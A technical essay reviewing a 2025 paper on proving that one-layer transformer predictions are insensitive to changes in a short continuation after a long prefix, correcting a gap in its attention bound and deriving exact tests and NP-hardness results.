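It is unclear which normalisation the trained model used. The appendix gives an explicit formula, but the usual normalisation layers in deep-learning libraries work token by token, so a model built with one of them would not match that formula. Stambler and colleagues do not link to any code on the paper's public listing, so a reader cannot check which normalisation the model used or whether their program uses the formulas as printed.

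### A gap in the attention bound

Whether the proof of Lemma 4.12 is valid also depends on the choice of normalisation. This assessment is based on a reading of the lemma and proof as Stambler and colleagues posted them in February 2025, not on a published correction. The May 2025 revision may word these passages differently.

The gap is in the reweighting term. Let p_i be the attention weight of fixed position i under one continuation and p_i′ its weight under another, and let v_i be its value vector. If the values stay the same, the fixed tokens' contribution changes by at most

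the sum over i of |p_i − p_i′| × (largest entry of v_i in absolute value).

The printed proof drops the absolute value signs around p_i − p_i′ partway through. Some weights may rise while others fall, so without the signs these changes cancel, leaving only the change in the total fixed mass. The proof then uses the range of that total as its bound.

This step is correct when the fixed scores are constant. Each fixed position then has a constant share of the fixed mass, so all the fixed weights change by the same proportion. If the fixed mass drops from 0.9 to 0.7, every fixed weight drops by 22 per cent, and the individual drops add up to exactly 0.2, with no cancellation.

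The step fails if the fixed scores can change relative to each other. Suppose two fixed positions have attention weights 0.9 and 0.1 under one continuation and 0.1 and 0.9 under another. The weights total 1 both times, so the reweighting term is zero. But if the values at the two positions are 1 and −1, the output changes by 1.6, from 0.8 to −0.8.

Normalising across positions makes such a change possible because the continuation affects the scale and shift, which affect the prefix tokens' keys and the query token's query. In the two-token example above, an entry changed sign this way, and a score that depends on that entry would change sign too. The gap between the two scores only has to go from 2.2 to −2.2 to swap the weights.

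The other terms of the lemma do not reliably make up for this. The free-token term is close to zero if the free tokens get little attention. The renormalisation term covers changes in the fixed tokens' values, but it does not depend on the size of the query and key matrices. If those matrices have large entries, a tiny change in the normalised vectors can completely reorder the scores while barely changing the values.

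A program can repair the bound with numbers it already has. Each position has a lowest and a highest score, so the highest possible weight of fixed position i is

exp(highest score of i) / (exp(highest score of i) + the sum of exp(lowest score) over all other positions),

where the other positions include the free ones. Swapping highest and lowest gives its lowest possible weight. No weight can change by more than the width of its own range, so the sum of these widths over the fixed positions is a valid replacement for the width of the total's range. In the example with two positions, each weight ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The sum is 1.6, exactly the change that occurs.

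When the fixed scores are constant, the sum equals the width of the fixed mass's range, so the repair does not loosen the bound in the case where the original argument was right. The sum can also be capped at twice the highest fixed mass, because the absolute changes cannot add up to more than the two totals combined.

The repaired term is useful only if the prefix scores are nearly constant. Suppose a long prefix takes almost all the attention, each of its tokens has a small weight, and each score can move by 0.1 in either direction. The widths of the weights' ranges then add up to about 0.40. The weights can actually change by at most about 0.20 in total, because they must sum to one and so can't all be at the top of their ranges. If the scores can move by 0.44 in either direction, the widths add up to about 2, which is no better than assuming that the attention within the prefix could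 change completely.

The printed lemma has other errors that a program would need to correct. The reweighting term leaves out the value matrix, so it uses the size of a token's normalised vector instead of the size of its value vector. The proof includes the matrix until the last line. If the matrix makes the vectors three times larger, the printed term is a third of the correct size. The version of the lemma for reordering classes also omits the matrix.

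The coefficient of the renormalisation term is the highest free mass in the lemma's statement but the highest fixed mass in its proof. The proof is right, because the term concerns the fixed tokens' values, which the head weights by the fixed tokens' attention. The difference is large precisely when a long prefix works well. If the free mass is at most 0.05, the fixed mass could be close to 1, and the statement's term could be 20 times too small. The reweighting term also has a harmless mismatch, with a coefficient of 2 in the statement and 1 in the last line of the proof.

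With all these corrections, the bound on one head becomes

W_att ≤ R × (largest entry in any fixed token's value vector) + 2 × (highest free mass) × (largest entry in any token's value vector) + (highest fixed mass) × (Lipschitz constant of the value matrix) × (largest change in any fixed token's normalised vector),

where R is the sum of the fixed positions' ranges.

The gap puts one of the paper's results in doubt, the guarantee for arbitrary continuations when the model normalises across positions. The repair restores this guarantee with a looser bound. Stambler and colleagues report no run of Algorithm 1. Their experiment used only reorderings, which leave the scale and shift unchanged, so the fixed scores are constant and the faulty step is valid. Their limit theorem for a repeated token also still holds. It covers a model without positional encoding, and every fixed position holds the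 same token, so all the fixed scores are equal and all the fixed weights change together.

### A toy model with two output tokens

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how the corrected test behaves. It has one attention head, no positional encoding and ordinary normalisation. It outputs one of two tokens, A or B, and its two value coordinates are their logits. The feed-forward and identity parts contribute nothing, and U is 1.

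Let a position's *raw weight* be the exponential of its attention score, before the softmax divides by the total. The prefix and the query token together have a raw weight of 9, and each of them has the value (1, −1), which favours A. Each free position can hold one of three tokens, x, y or z. With one free position, the possible results are:

| Free token | Raw weight | Value (A, B) | Free mass | Output logits (A, B) | Margin of A over B |
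|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | (−1.5, 1.5) | 1/10 = 0.10 | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.50 |
| y | 4 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 4/13 = 0.31 | (0.54, −0.54) | 1.08 |
| z | 2 | (1, −1) | 2/11 = 0.18 | (1, −1) | 2.00 |

A wins every time, so the model is insensitive for one free token. The true worst-case deviation is 1 − 0.54, or about 0.46. The largest margin is 2, from z, so half of it is 1. If the program had the exact value of W, the margin rule would succeed easily.

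Algorithm 1 has only its bound on W. The free mass is between 0.10 and 0.31, a range of 0.21. The largest value entry of any fixed token is 1, so the reweighting term is 0.21. The largest value entry of any free token is 1.5, which belongs to x, so the free-token term is 2 × 0.31 × 1.5, or about 0.92. The renormalisation term is zero. The bound is therefore about 1.13, which exceeds 1, so the test is inconclusive. With the lemma's stated coefficient of 2 in the reweighting term, the bound would be 1.34.

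Most of the excess comes from the free-token term. It combines the extreme value of x with the high attention that only y gets. It also allows that extreme value to raise A's logit under one continuation and lower it under another, although no free token raises the logit by more than z does.

Adding the same constant to every value also changes the bound, even though the real deviation stays the same. For example, adding 10 to both value coordinates of every token raises every output logit by exactly 10, because the attention weights sum to one, so the differences between continuations do not change. W is still 0.46, but the largest value entries are now 11 for the fixed tokens and 11.5 for the free ones, and the bound rises to about 9.4. Something similar can happen in a real model, because the learned offset β of the normalisation adds the same vector to every token's value.

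### Bounding the margin directly

The program can avoid much of this waste by bounding the margin itself. For the toy model, let f be the free mass. The fixed tokens have the value (1, −1), which gives A a margin of 2, and they have 1 − f of the attention. The free tokens have the rest. The worst of them for A is x, whose value gives A a margin of −3. So

margin of A over B ≥ 2(1 − f) − 3f = 2 − 5f.

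With one free token, f is at most 4/13, and the margin is at least 0.46. The model therefore outputs A for every choice of free token, which proves that it is insensitive. Algorithm 1 used the same attention weights and values but failed to prove this.

The same argument works for any one-layer model with ordinary normalisation. Let k be the token that the model picks on a test run, and let j be a competitor. The program needs a few constants:

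- c, the margin of k over j that the feed-forward and identity parts contribute;
- a, the margin that the fixed tokens' average value contributes, with each token counted according to its share of the fixed mass;
- b, the lowest margin that any free token's value can contribute.

For a model with one head,

margin of k over j ≥ c + (1 − f)a + fb.

The fixed tokens' average value is a constant because their scores and values are constants. The right-hand side is linear in f, so its minimum is at one end of f's range, and the program only has to check the two ends. If this minimum is positive for every competitor j, the model is insensitive. With several heads, the program adds the contributions, using each head's range for f.

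Applying the unembedding to each value vector before taking any maximum or minimum removes the Lipschitz constant U from the calculation. The program no longer has to assume that changes in 512 coordinates combine in the worst possible way, because it computes exactly how each token's value affects each output logit. An offset common to all the values does not loosen the bound either, since it changes every continuation's margin by the same amount, which the formula includes exactly.

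The factor of two from the margin rule also disappears, because a free token's effects on logits k and j are combined into one number, their difference. A token that raises both logits equally doesn't change the margin.

For the BERT vocabulary, the program needs a table of about 930 million entries per head, one for each pair of a free token and an output token. Computing each entry takes an inner product of at most 512 terms. This is a modest calculation for a graphics processor, and the program can reuse the table for any prefix.

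The direct bound is still not exact. With two free tokens in the toy model, the free mass f is highest when both tokens are y, at 8/17 or about 0.47. The bound 2 − 5f is then about −0.35, so the test is inconclusive, as it is for any free mass above 0.4.

The model is still insensitive. Two copies of y give a margin of 0.59, the smallest for any pair. Two copies of x have worse values but receive much less attention, so they leave a margin of 1.09. The bound fails because it combines the value of x with the raw weight of y, and no token in the vocabulary has both. An exact calculation, which keeps each token's value and weight together, shows that A wins with up to four free tokens.

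## Reorderings of a known text, and the 2025 experiment

Much of the slack in Algorithm 1 comes from not knowing which tokens the continuation contains. A reordering class removes that uncertainty because all its continuations contain the same tokens in different orders. Stambler and colleagues wrote Algorithm 2 for this case, and it is the only procedure they report running on a trained model.

### What stays constant when tokens trade places

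Reordering leaves the means and variances unchanged, so the scale and shift of the normalisation are known numbers instead of ranges. Each token therefore has the same normalised vector at every position. The feed-forward and identity parts are also constant, so the bound reduces to U × W_att, as it does for arbitrary continuations under ordinary normalisation.

With the normalisation in the 2025 paper, this makes the bound much smaller. In the earlier example with 10,000 positions and 10 free tokens, the feed-forward and identity parts alone added more than 500 to the bound. With ordinary normalisation, restricting the input to reorderings helps only with attention.

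Inside the attention head, the prefix and the query token have constant scores, so the step that can fail in Lemma 4.12 is valid here. The free tokens' values are also constant. The program takes the largest value entry over the few tokens of the known text, whereas Algorithm 1 must take it over all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary.

Only the free tokens' attention scores can still change, because reordering changes their distances from the query token. The continuation ends right before the query token, so these distances run from 1 to n_free no matter how long the prefix is.

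Algorithm 2 has five steps:

1. Compute the scale and shift from the prefix, the known text and the query token.
2. Add up the raw weights (the exponentials of the attention scores) of the prefix and the query token. Call the total B.
3. Find the lowest and highest totals, A_min and A_max, that the free tokens' raw weights can reach in any order.
4. Compute the range of the free mass, from A_min / (A_min + B) to A_max / (A_max + B).
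5. Bound W_att, multiply by U, and compare the result with half the margin.

With the value matrix restored, the bound in the last step is

W_att ≤ (width of the free mass's range) × (largest entry in any fixed token's value vector) + 2 × (highest free mass) × (largest entry in any free token's value vector).

### Finding the extreme orderings

The third step needs a table with a row for each free token and a column for each free position. Each entry is the raw weight the token would have at that position. If a word appears twice in the text, each copy gets its own row.

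Stambler and colleagues give two ways to get A_min and A_max from this table. The simple one adds up the largest entry in each column to bound A_max, and the smallest entry in each column to bound A_min. This is valid but can be loose, because it may use the same token at every position.

The other way is a *linear program*, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also linear. Write a_jt for the attention score of token t at position j, and let x_jt be 1 if token t stands at position j and 0 otherwise. The program for A_min is to minimise

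the sum over all j and t of exp(a_jt) × x_jt,

where the x_jt for each position sum to 1, the x_jt for each token sum to 1, and no x_jt is negative. Maximising the same sum gives A_max.

The objective printed in the paper sums the scores of all the tokens at a position before exponentiating, then multiplies the result by an x_jt whose t is undefined. The accompanying proof describes a search for the permutation with the smallest total, so the version above is clearly the intended one.

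The constraints don't require x_jt to be 0 or 1, so a solution could place half of a token at one position and half at another, which is impossible in a real text. Stambler and colleagues therefore treat the program as a relaxation. Its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum, so it is a valid lower bound, but they don't claim that the two are equal.

The relaxed program's optimum equals the best total for a real ordering. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of permutation tables, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. For two tokens, the table with 0.5 in every cell is the average of the two possible orders. The objective is linear, so its value for a mixture is the same weighted average of its values for the permutations, and at least one of those permutations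 must do at least as well as the mixture.

This makes the program an instance of the *assignment problem*, usually described as matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, solves it without a general linear-programming solver. Modern versions take a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of tokens. For 25 tokens, the cube is 15,625, while there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orderings.

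The pseudocode has two more slips that could make a program unsound. Algorithm 2 doesn't divide the fixed tokens' scores by √512, or about 22.6. The linear program also omits this division, but the simple bound includes it. A program that combined Algorithm 2 with the simple bound as printed would therefore compare unscaled fixed scores with scaled free ones. If the fixed scores were positive, the prefix would appear to take far more of the attention than it does. The loop in the simple bound also runs one position too far and counts the query position as free, which raises a total that is supposed to be a lower bound.

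### A case with three tokens

Suppose the continuation consists of "heavy", "fish" and "cords" in some order, with these raw weights:

| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| fish | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| cords | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The simple bound's highest total, 14, comes from placing "heavy" at all three positions, and its lowest, 4, comes from placing "cords" at all three. The totals for the six real orders range from 7 for "cords fish heavy" (2 + 2 + 3) to 10 for "fish heavy cords" (4 + 5 + 1). Placing the largest entry first, which is 6 for "heavy" at position 1, does not find the maximum, because the other two tokens can then add only 3, for a total of 9.

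Let the prefix and the query token have a total raw weight of 90, let the largest value entry be 1 for both fixed and free tokens, and let U be 1. The two methods then give:

| Method | Free mass | Bound on W | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bound | 0.043 to 0.135 | 0.36 | above 0.72 |
| Assignment problem | 0.072 to 0.100 | 0.23 | above 0.46 |

If the margin is 0.6, the assignment problem yields a proof and the simple bound doesn't.

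The range of the free mass is now exact, but the bound on W is still loose. Suppose that in one output logit, the fixed tokens have the value 1 and all three free tokens have the value −1. The logit then equals 1 minus twice the free mass and stays between 0.80 and 0.86, so the true deviation is about 0.06, roughly a quarter of the bound. As in the toy model, most of the excess comes from the free-token term.

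### The trained model and its texts

For the experiment, Stambler and colleagues trained their one-layer model on AG News, a collection of news stories. They trained it for 20 passes through the text, in batches of 8, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00005. They do not report how well the trained model predicts text.

They tried three kinds of prefix, with lengths of up to 500 tokens:

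- random letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks;
- sentences from the AG News test set, joined together;
- the phrase "what is it", which is three tokens, repeated over and over.

Every prefix began with a marker for the start of the text, and the query token was always a question mark.

The free tokens came from either a slightly misquoted line from *Hamlet*, from "To be or not to be" to "the slings and arrows", or a sentence from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* about an old man's blotched face and scarred hands. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the *Hamlet* passage has 26 tokens and, allowing for repeated words, about 3 × 10²⁴ distinct orders. BERT splits some rarer words into pieces, so the real number is probably higher. Each successful proof covers all of these orders.

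### How the bounds changed with length

With short prefixes, the bounds were far too large. The bound on W and the margin both stayed roughly flat until the input reached about 180 tokens in total. The bound then dropped sharply, and again at around 350. It tended to fall with longer prefixes of every kind, but it fell steadily only with the repeated phrase. With random tokens or news sentences, a longer prefix sometimes gave a worse bound than a shorter one.

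Stambler and colleagues published the results only as plots, so the values below are approximate, read from the scales in the February 2025 version. In every combination, the bound started at around 1,000.

| Prefix | Passage | Lowest bound on W | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | Hamlet | 0.01 | 14 to 30 |
| Repeated phrase | Hemingway | 0.3 | 12 to 30 |
| Random tokens | Hamlet | 0.1 | 0 to 20 |
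| Random tokens | Hemingway | 1 | 0 to 20 |
| News sentences | Hamlet | 1 | 0 to 20 |
| News sentences | Hemingway | 0.3 | 5 to 25 |

Half the margin was never more than about 15, so no proof was possible while the bound was in the hundreds. After the drops, the bound could fall well below 15. The repeated phrase also helped, because its margin never fell below about 12. With random tokens, and with news sentences before the *Hamlet* passage, the margin came close to zero at some lengths, where even a very small bound on W can't give a proof.

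The long flat stretch suggests that when the prefix is short, the free tokens could receive nearly all the attention. Their total attention weight cannot exceed 1, which limits the bound, and the bound stays near this maximum until the prefix outweighs the continuation.

It is less clear why this happened so abruptly, and at about the same lengths for such different prefixes. The rotary encoding might be the cause, since it can give the same token a high score at one distance and a low score at another. For example, if a pair of coordinates completed a rotation about every 175 tokens, high scores could return at regular intervals, and the prefix would gain a lot of attention each time. The wording of the prefix is probably not the cause. Stambler and colleagues note the drops but do not explain them.

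The linear program seemed to help most with news sentences and the Hemingway passage. This is plausible because knowing the exact range of the free mass removes impossible orderings from the simple bound, but the factor of two in the free-token term remains.

The proofs also differ in how much error they can tolerate. The lemma for reorderings leaves out the value matrix, and it is unknown whether the program did the same. For the repeated phrase and the *Hamlet* passage, the lowest bound was hundreds of times smaller than half the margin, so the proof would still hold after a large correction to the bound. For random tokens and the Hemingway passage, the bound could grow by a factor of about ten at most before the proof failed. A mistake in scaling the attention scores could change the bound more in either case, because the scores are exponentiated.

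The experiment did not compare its bounds with the model's actual behaviour. Running the model on a few thousand random orders would have given a lower limit on W and some idea of how loose the bounds were. It would also have shown whether reordering ever changed the next token when the prefix was short. Since order matters only through the rotary encoding, the model may already have given the same token for almost every order with a 50-token prefix. If so, lengthening the prefix made the proof possible without changing the model's behaviour much.

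For trained models, Stambler and colleagues report no proof that covers arbitrary continuations. They give a formula for how the computing time grows, but no measured run times.

### Whether the proof survives generation

Stambler and colleagues checked how long the guarantee would last as the model generated text. They started from inputs of about 480 tokens for which they had a proof, let the model generate around a dozen more, and reran the test after adding each new token to the fixed text.

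With the *Hamlet* passage, the guarantee held throughout when the prefix was the repeated phrase or random tokens, and the bound on W stayed nearly constant. In the other four combinations (news sentences with *Hamlet*, and all three prefixes with Hemingway), the bound peaked after a few tokens and the test became inconclusive. The plot's scale for news sentences with Hemingway goes up to 30, about twice as high as in the other plots.

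Stambler and colleagues write that they added the generated tokens to the fixed string in their test, but they don't say where. In ordinary generation, a new token goes after the question mark, so the input becomes the prefix, the continuation, the question mark and then the new token. The new token becomes the query token because it is last, and all the attention scores have to be computed again with its query. The continuation is also one position further from the query token. If their program put the generated tokens in the prefix, before the continuation, it tested a different input from the one the model would receive during generation.

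Algorithm 2 needs only a small change to handle the ordinary case. It has to allow fixed tokens on both sides of the continuation, include all of them in B, and use the right distances for the rotary encoding. In the assignment problem, only the numbers in the table change.

### Later work on the same property

The paper's public listing, as of the May 2025 revision, names no journal or conference, and there is no sign of a published peer review. Stambler and colleagues do not appear to have released the program or the trained weights, so outside researchers would have difficulty repeating the experiment exactly. The model is small, though, so someone could train a similar one and implement the corrected algorithm from scratch.

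Later papers have developed the theory of insensitivity more than the algorithm. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, adopt the definition of an overwhelmed model and prove that prefixes that overwhelm the model exist for a broad class of transformers, with a mask and any number of layers. The main condition is that the numbers encoding position stay within a bounded region however long the text is. They say this class includes most modern language models.

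Their central result is a form of continuity. For any allowed change in the output probabilities, there is a fraction δ such that changing at most that fraction of the tokens, but not the last one, keeps the output within the allowed change. The fraction depends on the model and the allowed change, but not on the length of the text. A mask makes this harder to prove because early tokens influence many later ones, and changing the first token can considerably alter the vectors of the next few.

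Suppose a model continues every sufficiently long run of zeros with another zero, and the zero's lead in probability does not shrink as the run grows. Then, if the run is long enough, a few arbitrary tokens inserted before a final zero do not change the model's prediction. If δ were 0.01, 3,000 zeros would be enough for 30 arbitrary tokens. The same argument works for other sequences the model has learned to continue, but in a pattern such as 123123…, the correct next token depends on the length, so the argument covers one length at a time.

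The theorem guarantees that δ is positive without giving its value, so like the other limit theorems it gives no usable prefix length.

Pasten and colleagues also tested existing language models on a string of 190 zeros. They changed a set number of zeros at random, running 100 trials for each number. Changing one zero never changed any model's next token. With nine changes, nearly all the models still gave the same token in all 100 trials.

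Changes had the most effect near the end of the string and almost none near the start. This makes insensitivity harder to prove, because the continuation sits near the end, just before the query token. Replacing the usual softmax with a version that scales the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length also raised sensitivity markedly. This scaling works against dilution because it lets the gap between a free token's score and a prefix token's score grow with the text's length.

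Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, reach a related conclusion about prompts, meaning instructions placed before a user's query. They find that when the prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will, with high probability, take its answer straight from the prompt and give the same answer to all queries that share a length and a last token. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon".

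That setting matches a prefix followed by a continuation, with the same conditions on length and on the last token. The result also concerns the whole answer rather than a single token, as in the 2025 theorem. But it holds only with high probability, which allows exceptions, so a user would still need a separate proof for a particular model and prompt. Yu and colleagues found that prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task can avoid the problem, and they advise against very long prompts.

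## What the decision costs: exact for one head, hard beyond it

In the 2025 experiment, the test was often inconclusive. An exact test would show whether the model was sensitive or the bound was too loose. Such a test is practical for a layer with a single attention head. With a second head, or with a feed-forward part that processes the head's output, no known exact test is fast in every case.

### The cost claimed in 2025

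Stambler and colleagues state in their abstract that a proof takes Õ(n_fix² + n_free³) time and memory. Both grow no faster than a constant times n_fix² + n_free³, apart from logarithmic factors. The abstract does not include an explanation of where the two terms come from, but the algorithms suggest one.

The quadratic term matches the work of one full run of the model, which the program needs for the margin. Without a mask, every position attends to every other, so the number of attention scores in a full run is the square of the text's length. But a one-layer model's output depends only on the query token's scores, so a program can avoid the quadratic term by computing only those, which takes work proportional to the length.

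The cubic term matches the assignment problem in Algorithm 2, which the Hungarian method solves in about n_free³ steps. A general linear-programming solver would usually take longer, because the program has n_free² unknowns. Algorithm 1 has no assignment problem, so the cubic term has no obvious source there, even though the abstract gives the complexity for arbitrary continuations. Cubic memory also seems unnecessary, since the table for the assignment problem has only n_free² entries.

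The formula treats vocabulary size and embedding width as constants, but both are large. With 500 prefix tokens and 25 free ones, n_fix² + n_free³ is about 266,000, while a single run of the model already takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, most of them to compute keys and values. In Algorithm 1, the score ranges alone take about 2 × 10¹¹ products, roughly 750,000 times the formula's figure, because each range takes 262,144 products and there are 30,522 possible tokens at each of the 25 free positions.

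A graphics processor can still do this in seconds. At the text lengths in the experiment, the amount of computation depends mainly on the vocabulary and the embedding, and very little on the length.

The formula also covers only one continuation length. The definition of an overwhelmed model requires repeating the calculation for every length up to n_free, which raises the claimed amount of computation to about n_free × n_fix² + n_free⁴/4.

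### An exact test for one head

A program that can only run the model and look at its output is unlikely to find an exact answer. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier of this kind needs, in the worst case, a number of runs proportional to the number of inputs. A program that can read the weights can do much better.

The exact test below does not seem to have been published in this form, but it follows from the softmax formula in a few lines. It applies to a model with one layer, one head, ordinary per-token normalisation, and a feed-forward part that runs in parallel with attention.

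Let k be the token that wins on a test run, and let j be a competitor. Write w_i for the raw weight of position i, meaning the exponential of its attention score. Let m_i be the margin of k over j that the value at position i would contribute if it received all the attention, and let c be the constant margin from the feed-forward and identity parts. Then

margin of k over j = c + (sum of w_i m_i) / (sum of w_i).

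The attention weights sum to one, so c can move inside the average:

margin of k over j = (sum of w_i (m_i + c)) / (sum of w_i).

The denominator is always positive, so k beats j exactly when the numerator is positive. The numerator is a plain sum with one term per position. The terms for the prefix and the query token are constant. The term for a free position depends only on which token is there and how far it is from the query token, and changing that token leaves every other term as it was. The program can therefore find the worst token for each free position separately:

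lowest numerator = (sum of the fixed positions' terms) + (sum, over the free positions, of the lowest term that any token gives there).

If this is positive for every competitor j, the model is insensitive. If it is zero or negative for some j, the worst tokens form a real continuation on which j beats or ties with k. So the test is never inconclusive, and when it fails, it gives the user a continuation to try.

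The earlier bounds were loose because they did not account for free tokens competing for attention. That competition appears only in the denominator, which affects the size of the margin but not its sign. Agarwal and colleagues use the same structure to show that a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time, can compute a head's output by keeping running totals for the numerator and the denominator.

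In the toy model with output tokens A and B, the fixed tokens have a total raw weight of 9 and a margin of 2, so they contribute 18. The free tokens contribute these amounts:

| Free token | Raw weight | Margin of A over B | Term in the numerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| y | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The worst token is y, so the lowest numerator for n free tokens is 18 − 4n, which is 2 for four free tokens and −2 for five. With five copies of y, the denominator is 9 + 20 = 29 and the margin is −2/29, or about −0.07, so the model outputs B. The model is therefore insensitive up to exactly four free tokens. Algorithm 1 could not prove insensitivity even for one free token, and the direct bound on the margin failed at two.

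The same method gives the size of the smallest margin. To find out whether the margin can fall below some number, such as 0.5, the program subtracts 0.5 from every m_i and runs the test again. Repeating this a few times with different numbers narrows down the minimum. In 1967, Werner Dinkelbach published a general method of this kind for minimising ratios.

For the BERT vocabulary, the program first computes how every token's value affects every output logit, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications once per model. It then searches 30,522 tokens at each free position for each competitor, which comes to about 2 × 10¹⁰ terms for 25 free positions. The work grows linearly in n_fix and n_free.

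Checking every shorter length takes little extra computation. At each length, the free positions are at distances 1, 2, 3, and so on from the query token, so the lowest term at each distance stays the same and the program only has to recompute the prefix's scores.

Many models normalise the final vector once more before unembedding. If that normalisation has no learned offset, the test still works, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of a margin. With an offset, the test generally doesn't work, because the offset's effect relative to the rest of the vector depends on the standard deviation, which depends on the whole continuation.

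The closest earlier result seems to be a theorem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). It covers heads whose attention score is the sum of one number for the token and one for the position. For such a head, the lowest and highest weighted averages each occur when all the free positions hold the same token. This is because the position multiplies every token's term in the numerator by the same factor, so the same token is the worst at every position. Under rotary encoding, one token can be the worst at distance 3 and another at distance 30, so the worst continuation may be a mixture. The paper uses the theorem to bound a model's accuracy, not to prove insensitivity.

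### The exact test for reorderings

For a reordering class, the program can't choose the worst token for each position separately, because it has to use each token of the known text exactly once. Choosing the order with the lowest numerator is again an assignment problem. The table entries are the terms w(m + c) instead of the raw weights used in Algorithm 2, and there is one problem for each competitor.

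Take the three tokens "heavy", "fish" and "cords" with the raw weights from the earlier example. Suppose that their margins, including c, are 1, −1 and −3, and that the fixed tokens contribute 9 to the numerator:

| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| fish | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| cords | −6 | −3 | −3 |

The worst order is "cords fish heavy", with a total of −6 − 2 + 3 = −5. The numerator is then 4, so k wins in every order. This order also has the lowest total raw weight, 7, because "heavy" favours k and gets the least weight at the end. A method based only on the highest free mass would identify the wrong orders as the worst.

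With 25 tokens and 30,521 competitors, solving all the assignment problems takes about 5 × 10⁸ steps. Reordering does not affect the normalisation, so this test, unlike the one for arbitrary continuations, is valid even for the formula in the 2025 paper.

That paper's abstract describes the trained model as having "an attention head". If the model had exactly one, this test would decide every case in the experiment, including those where Algorithm 2 was inconclusive.

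### Where the separation breaks down

In many language models, the feed-forward part takes attention's output as its input. The margin is then no longer a weighted average of contributions from each position, and the exact question becomes *NP-hard*: a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one.

A short construction shows this. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", all of which must hold. Build a model whose vocabulary has two tokens for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", with as many free positions as there are variables. Let the head attend equally to every position, so that the feed-forward part can read off how often each token occurs. The feed-forward part then adds up two kinds of penalty:

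- for each variable, how far the number of its tokens is from one;
- for each clause, a penalty of 1 if none of the tokens make it true.

ReLU units can compute both. The total is a whole number that is zero only when every variable has exactly one token and every clause holds. Suppose the margin of k over j is this total minus one half. Then j wins only on a continuation that solves the formula, and with two or more variables, k always wins on some continuation. The model is therefore insensitive exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding that is a standard NP-hard problem.

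This model has one layer, one head and no positional encoding, so the feed-forward part alone is enough to cause the difficulty. The same difficulty arises without attention. The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, a program for verifying ReLU networks, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a plain ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its input and output.

Several heads cause a different problem, even if the feed-forward part runs in parallel. With two heads, the margin has the form

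c + N₁/D₁ + N₂/D₂,

where each head has its own numerator N and denominator D. Multiplying by both denominators gives products of sums, so the effect of a token at one position depends on the tokens at the others.

Two heads are enough to make the exact question NP-hard. Each number in a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, gets one free position, which can hold the token "left" or "right". At the position for 8, "left" has a raw weight of 8 in the first head and 0.008 in the second, and "right" has the reverse. The other positions work in the same way. The sum D₁ + D₂ is then the same whichever tokens the continuation contains.

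Suppose the fixed tokens have a raw weight of 8 in each head and only they contribute to the margin, so the margin is 1/D₁ + 1/D₂ minus a threshold. For a fixed D₁ + D₂, 1/D₁ + 1/D₂ is smallest when the two denominators are equal. Here that happens when 8 is on one side and 3 and 5 are on the other, which gives about 0.125. Any other choice gives at least 0.129. With a threshold of 0.127, the competitor wins only if the continuation splits the list into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether a list of numbers has such a split is the partition problem, another classic NP-hard problem.

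This second result is weaker in practice because the partition problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. For smaller numbers, a program can list every reachable sum. A similar method might work for a two-head model if the program rounds the raw weights in a safe direction, but the table of sums would grow quickly with each additional head.

A second layer removes the separation altogether. Its keys and values depend on the first layer's attention, so a free token affects the terms of other positions as well as its own.

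### Published hardness results

Theorists study a more general question than sensitivity, called *satisfiability*, which is whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. How hard this is to decide depends heavily on the kind of transformer.

*The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies models without a mask. Its main class of models uses *hard attention*, where a head divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. A small ReLU network computes the scores from inner products, and more ReLU networks combine the results. The positional encoding gives each position's number and the sum of all position numbers up to it.

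For this class, satisfiability is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every model. Sälzer and colleagues prove this by building transformers that check whether a text describes a valid arrangement of tiles, where only certain tiles may be neighbours. No program can decide, for every set of tiles, whether a valid arrangement exists. The undecidability result for transformers holds even if the number of bits in the computation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

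Undecidability requires texts of unlimited length, so it does not apply to a claim about at most n_free tokens, where a program can in principle try every continuation. With a limit on length, satisfiability is still NP-hard for any class that includes the one above, if running time is measured against the limit itself. If running time is measured against the number of digits in the limit, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of digits, even for a program that could guess the right text and only had to check it.

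Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that this makes satisfiability decidable even for texts of any length, with softmax or hard attention, if the positional encoding is periodic. The problem is then in NEXPTIME, the class of problems that a program able to guess can solve in at most exponential time. They also prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoding is not periodic and the arithmetic replaces any number that is too large with the largest one available.

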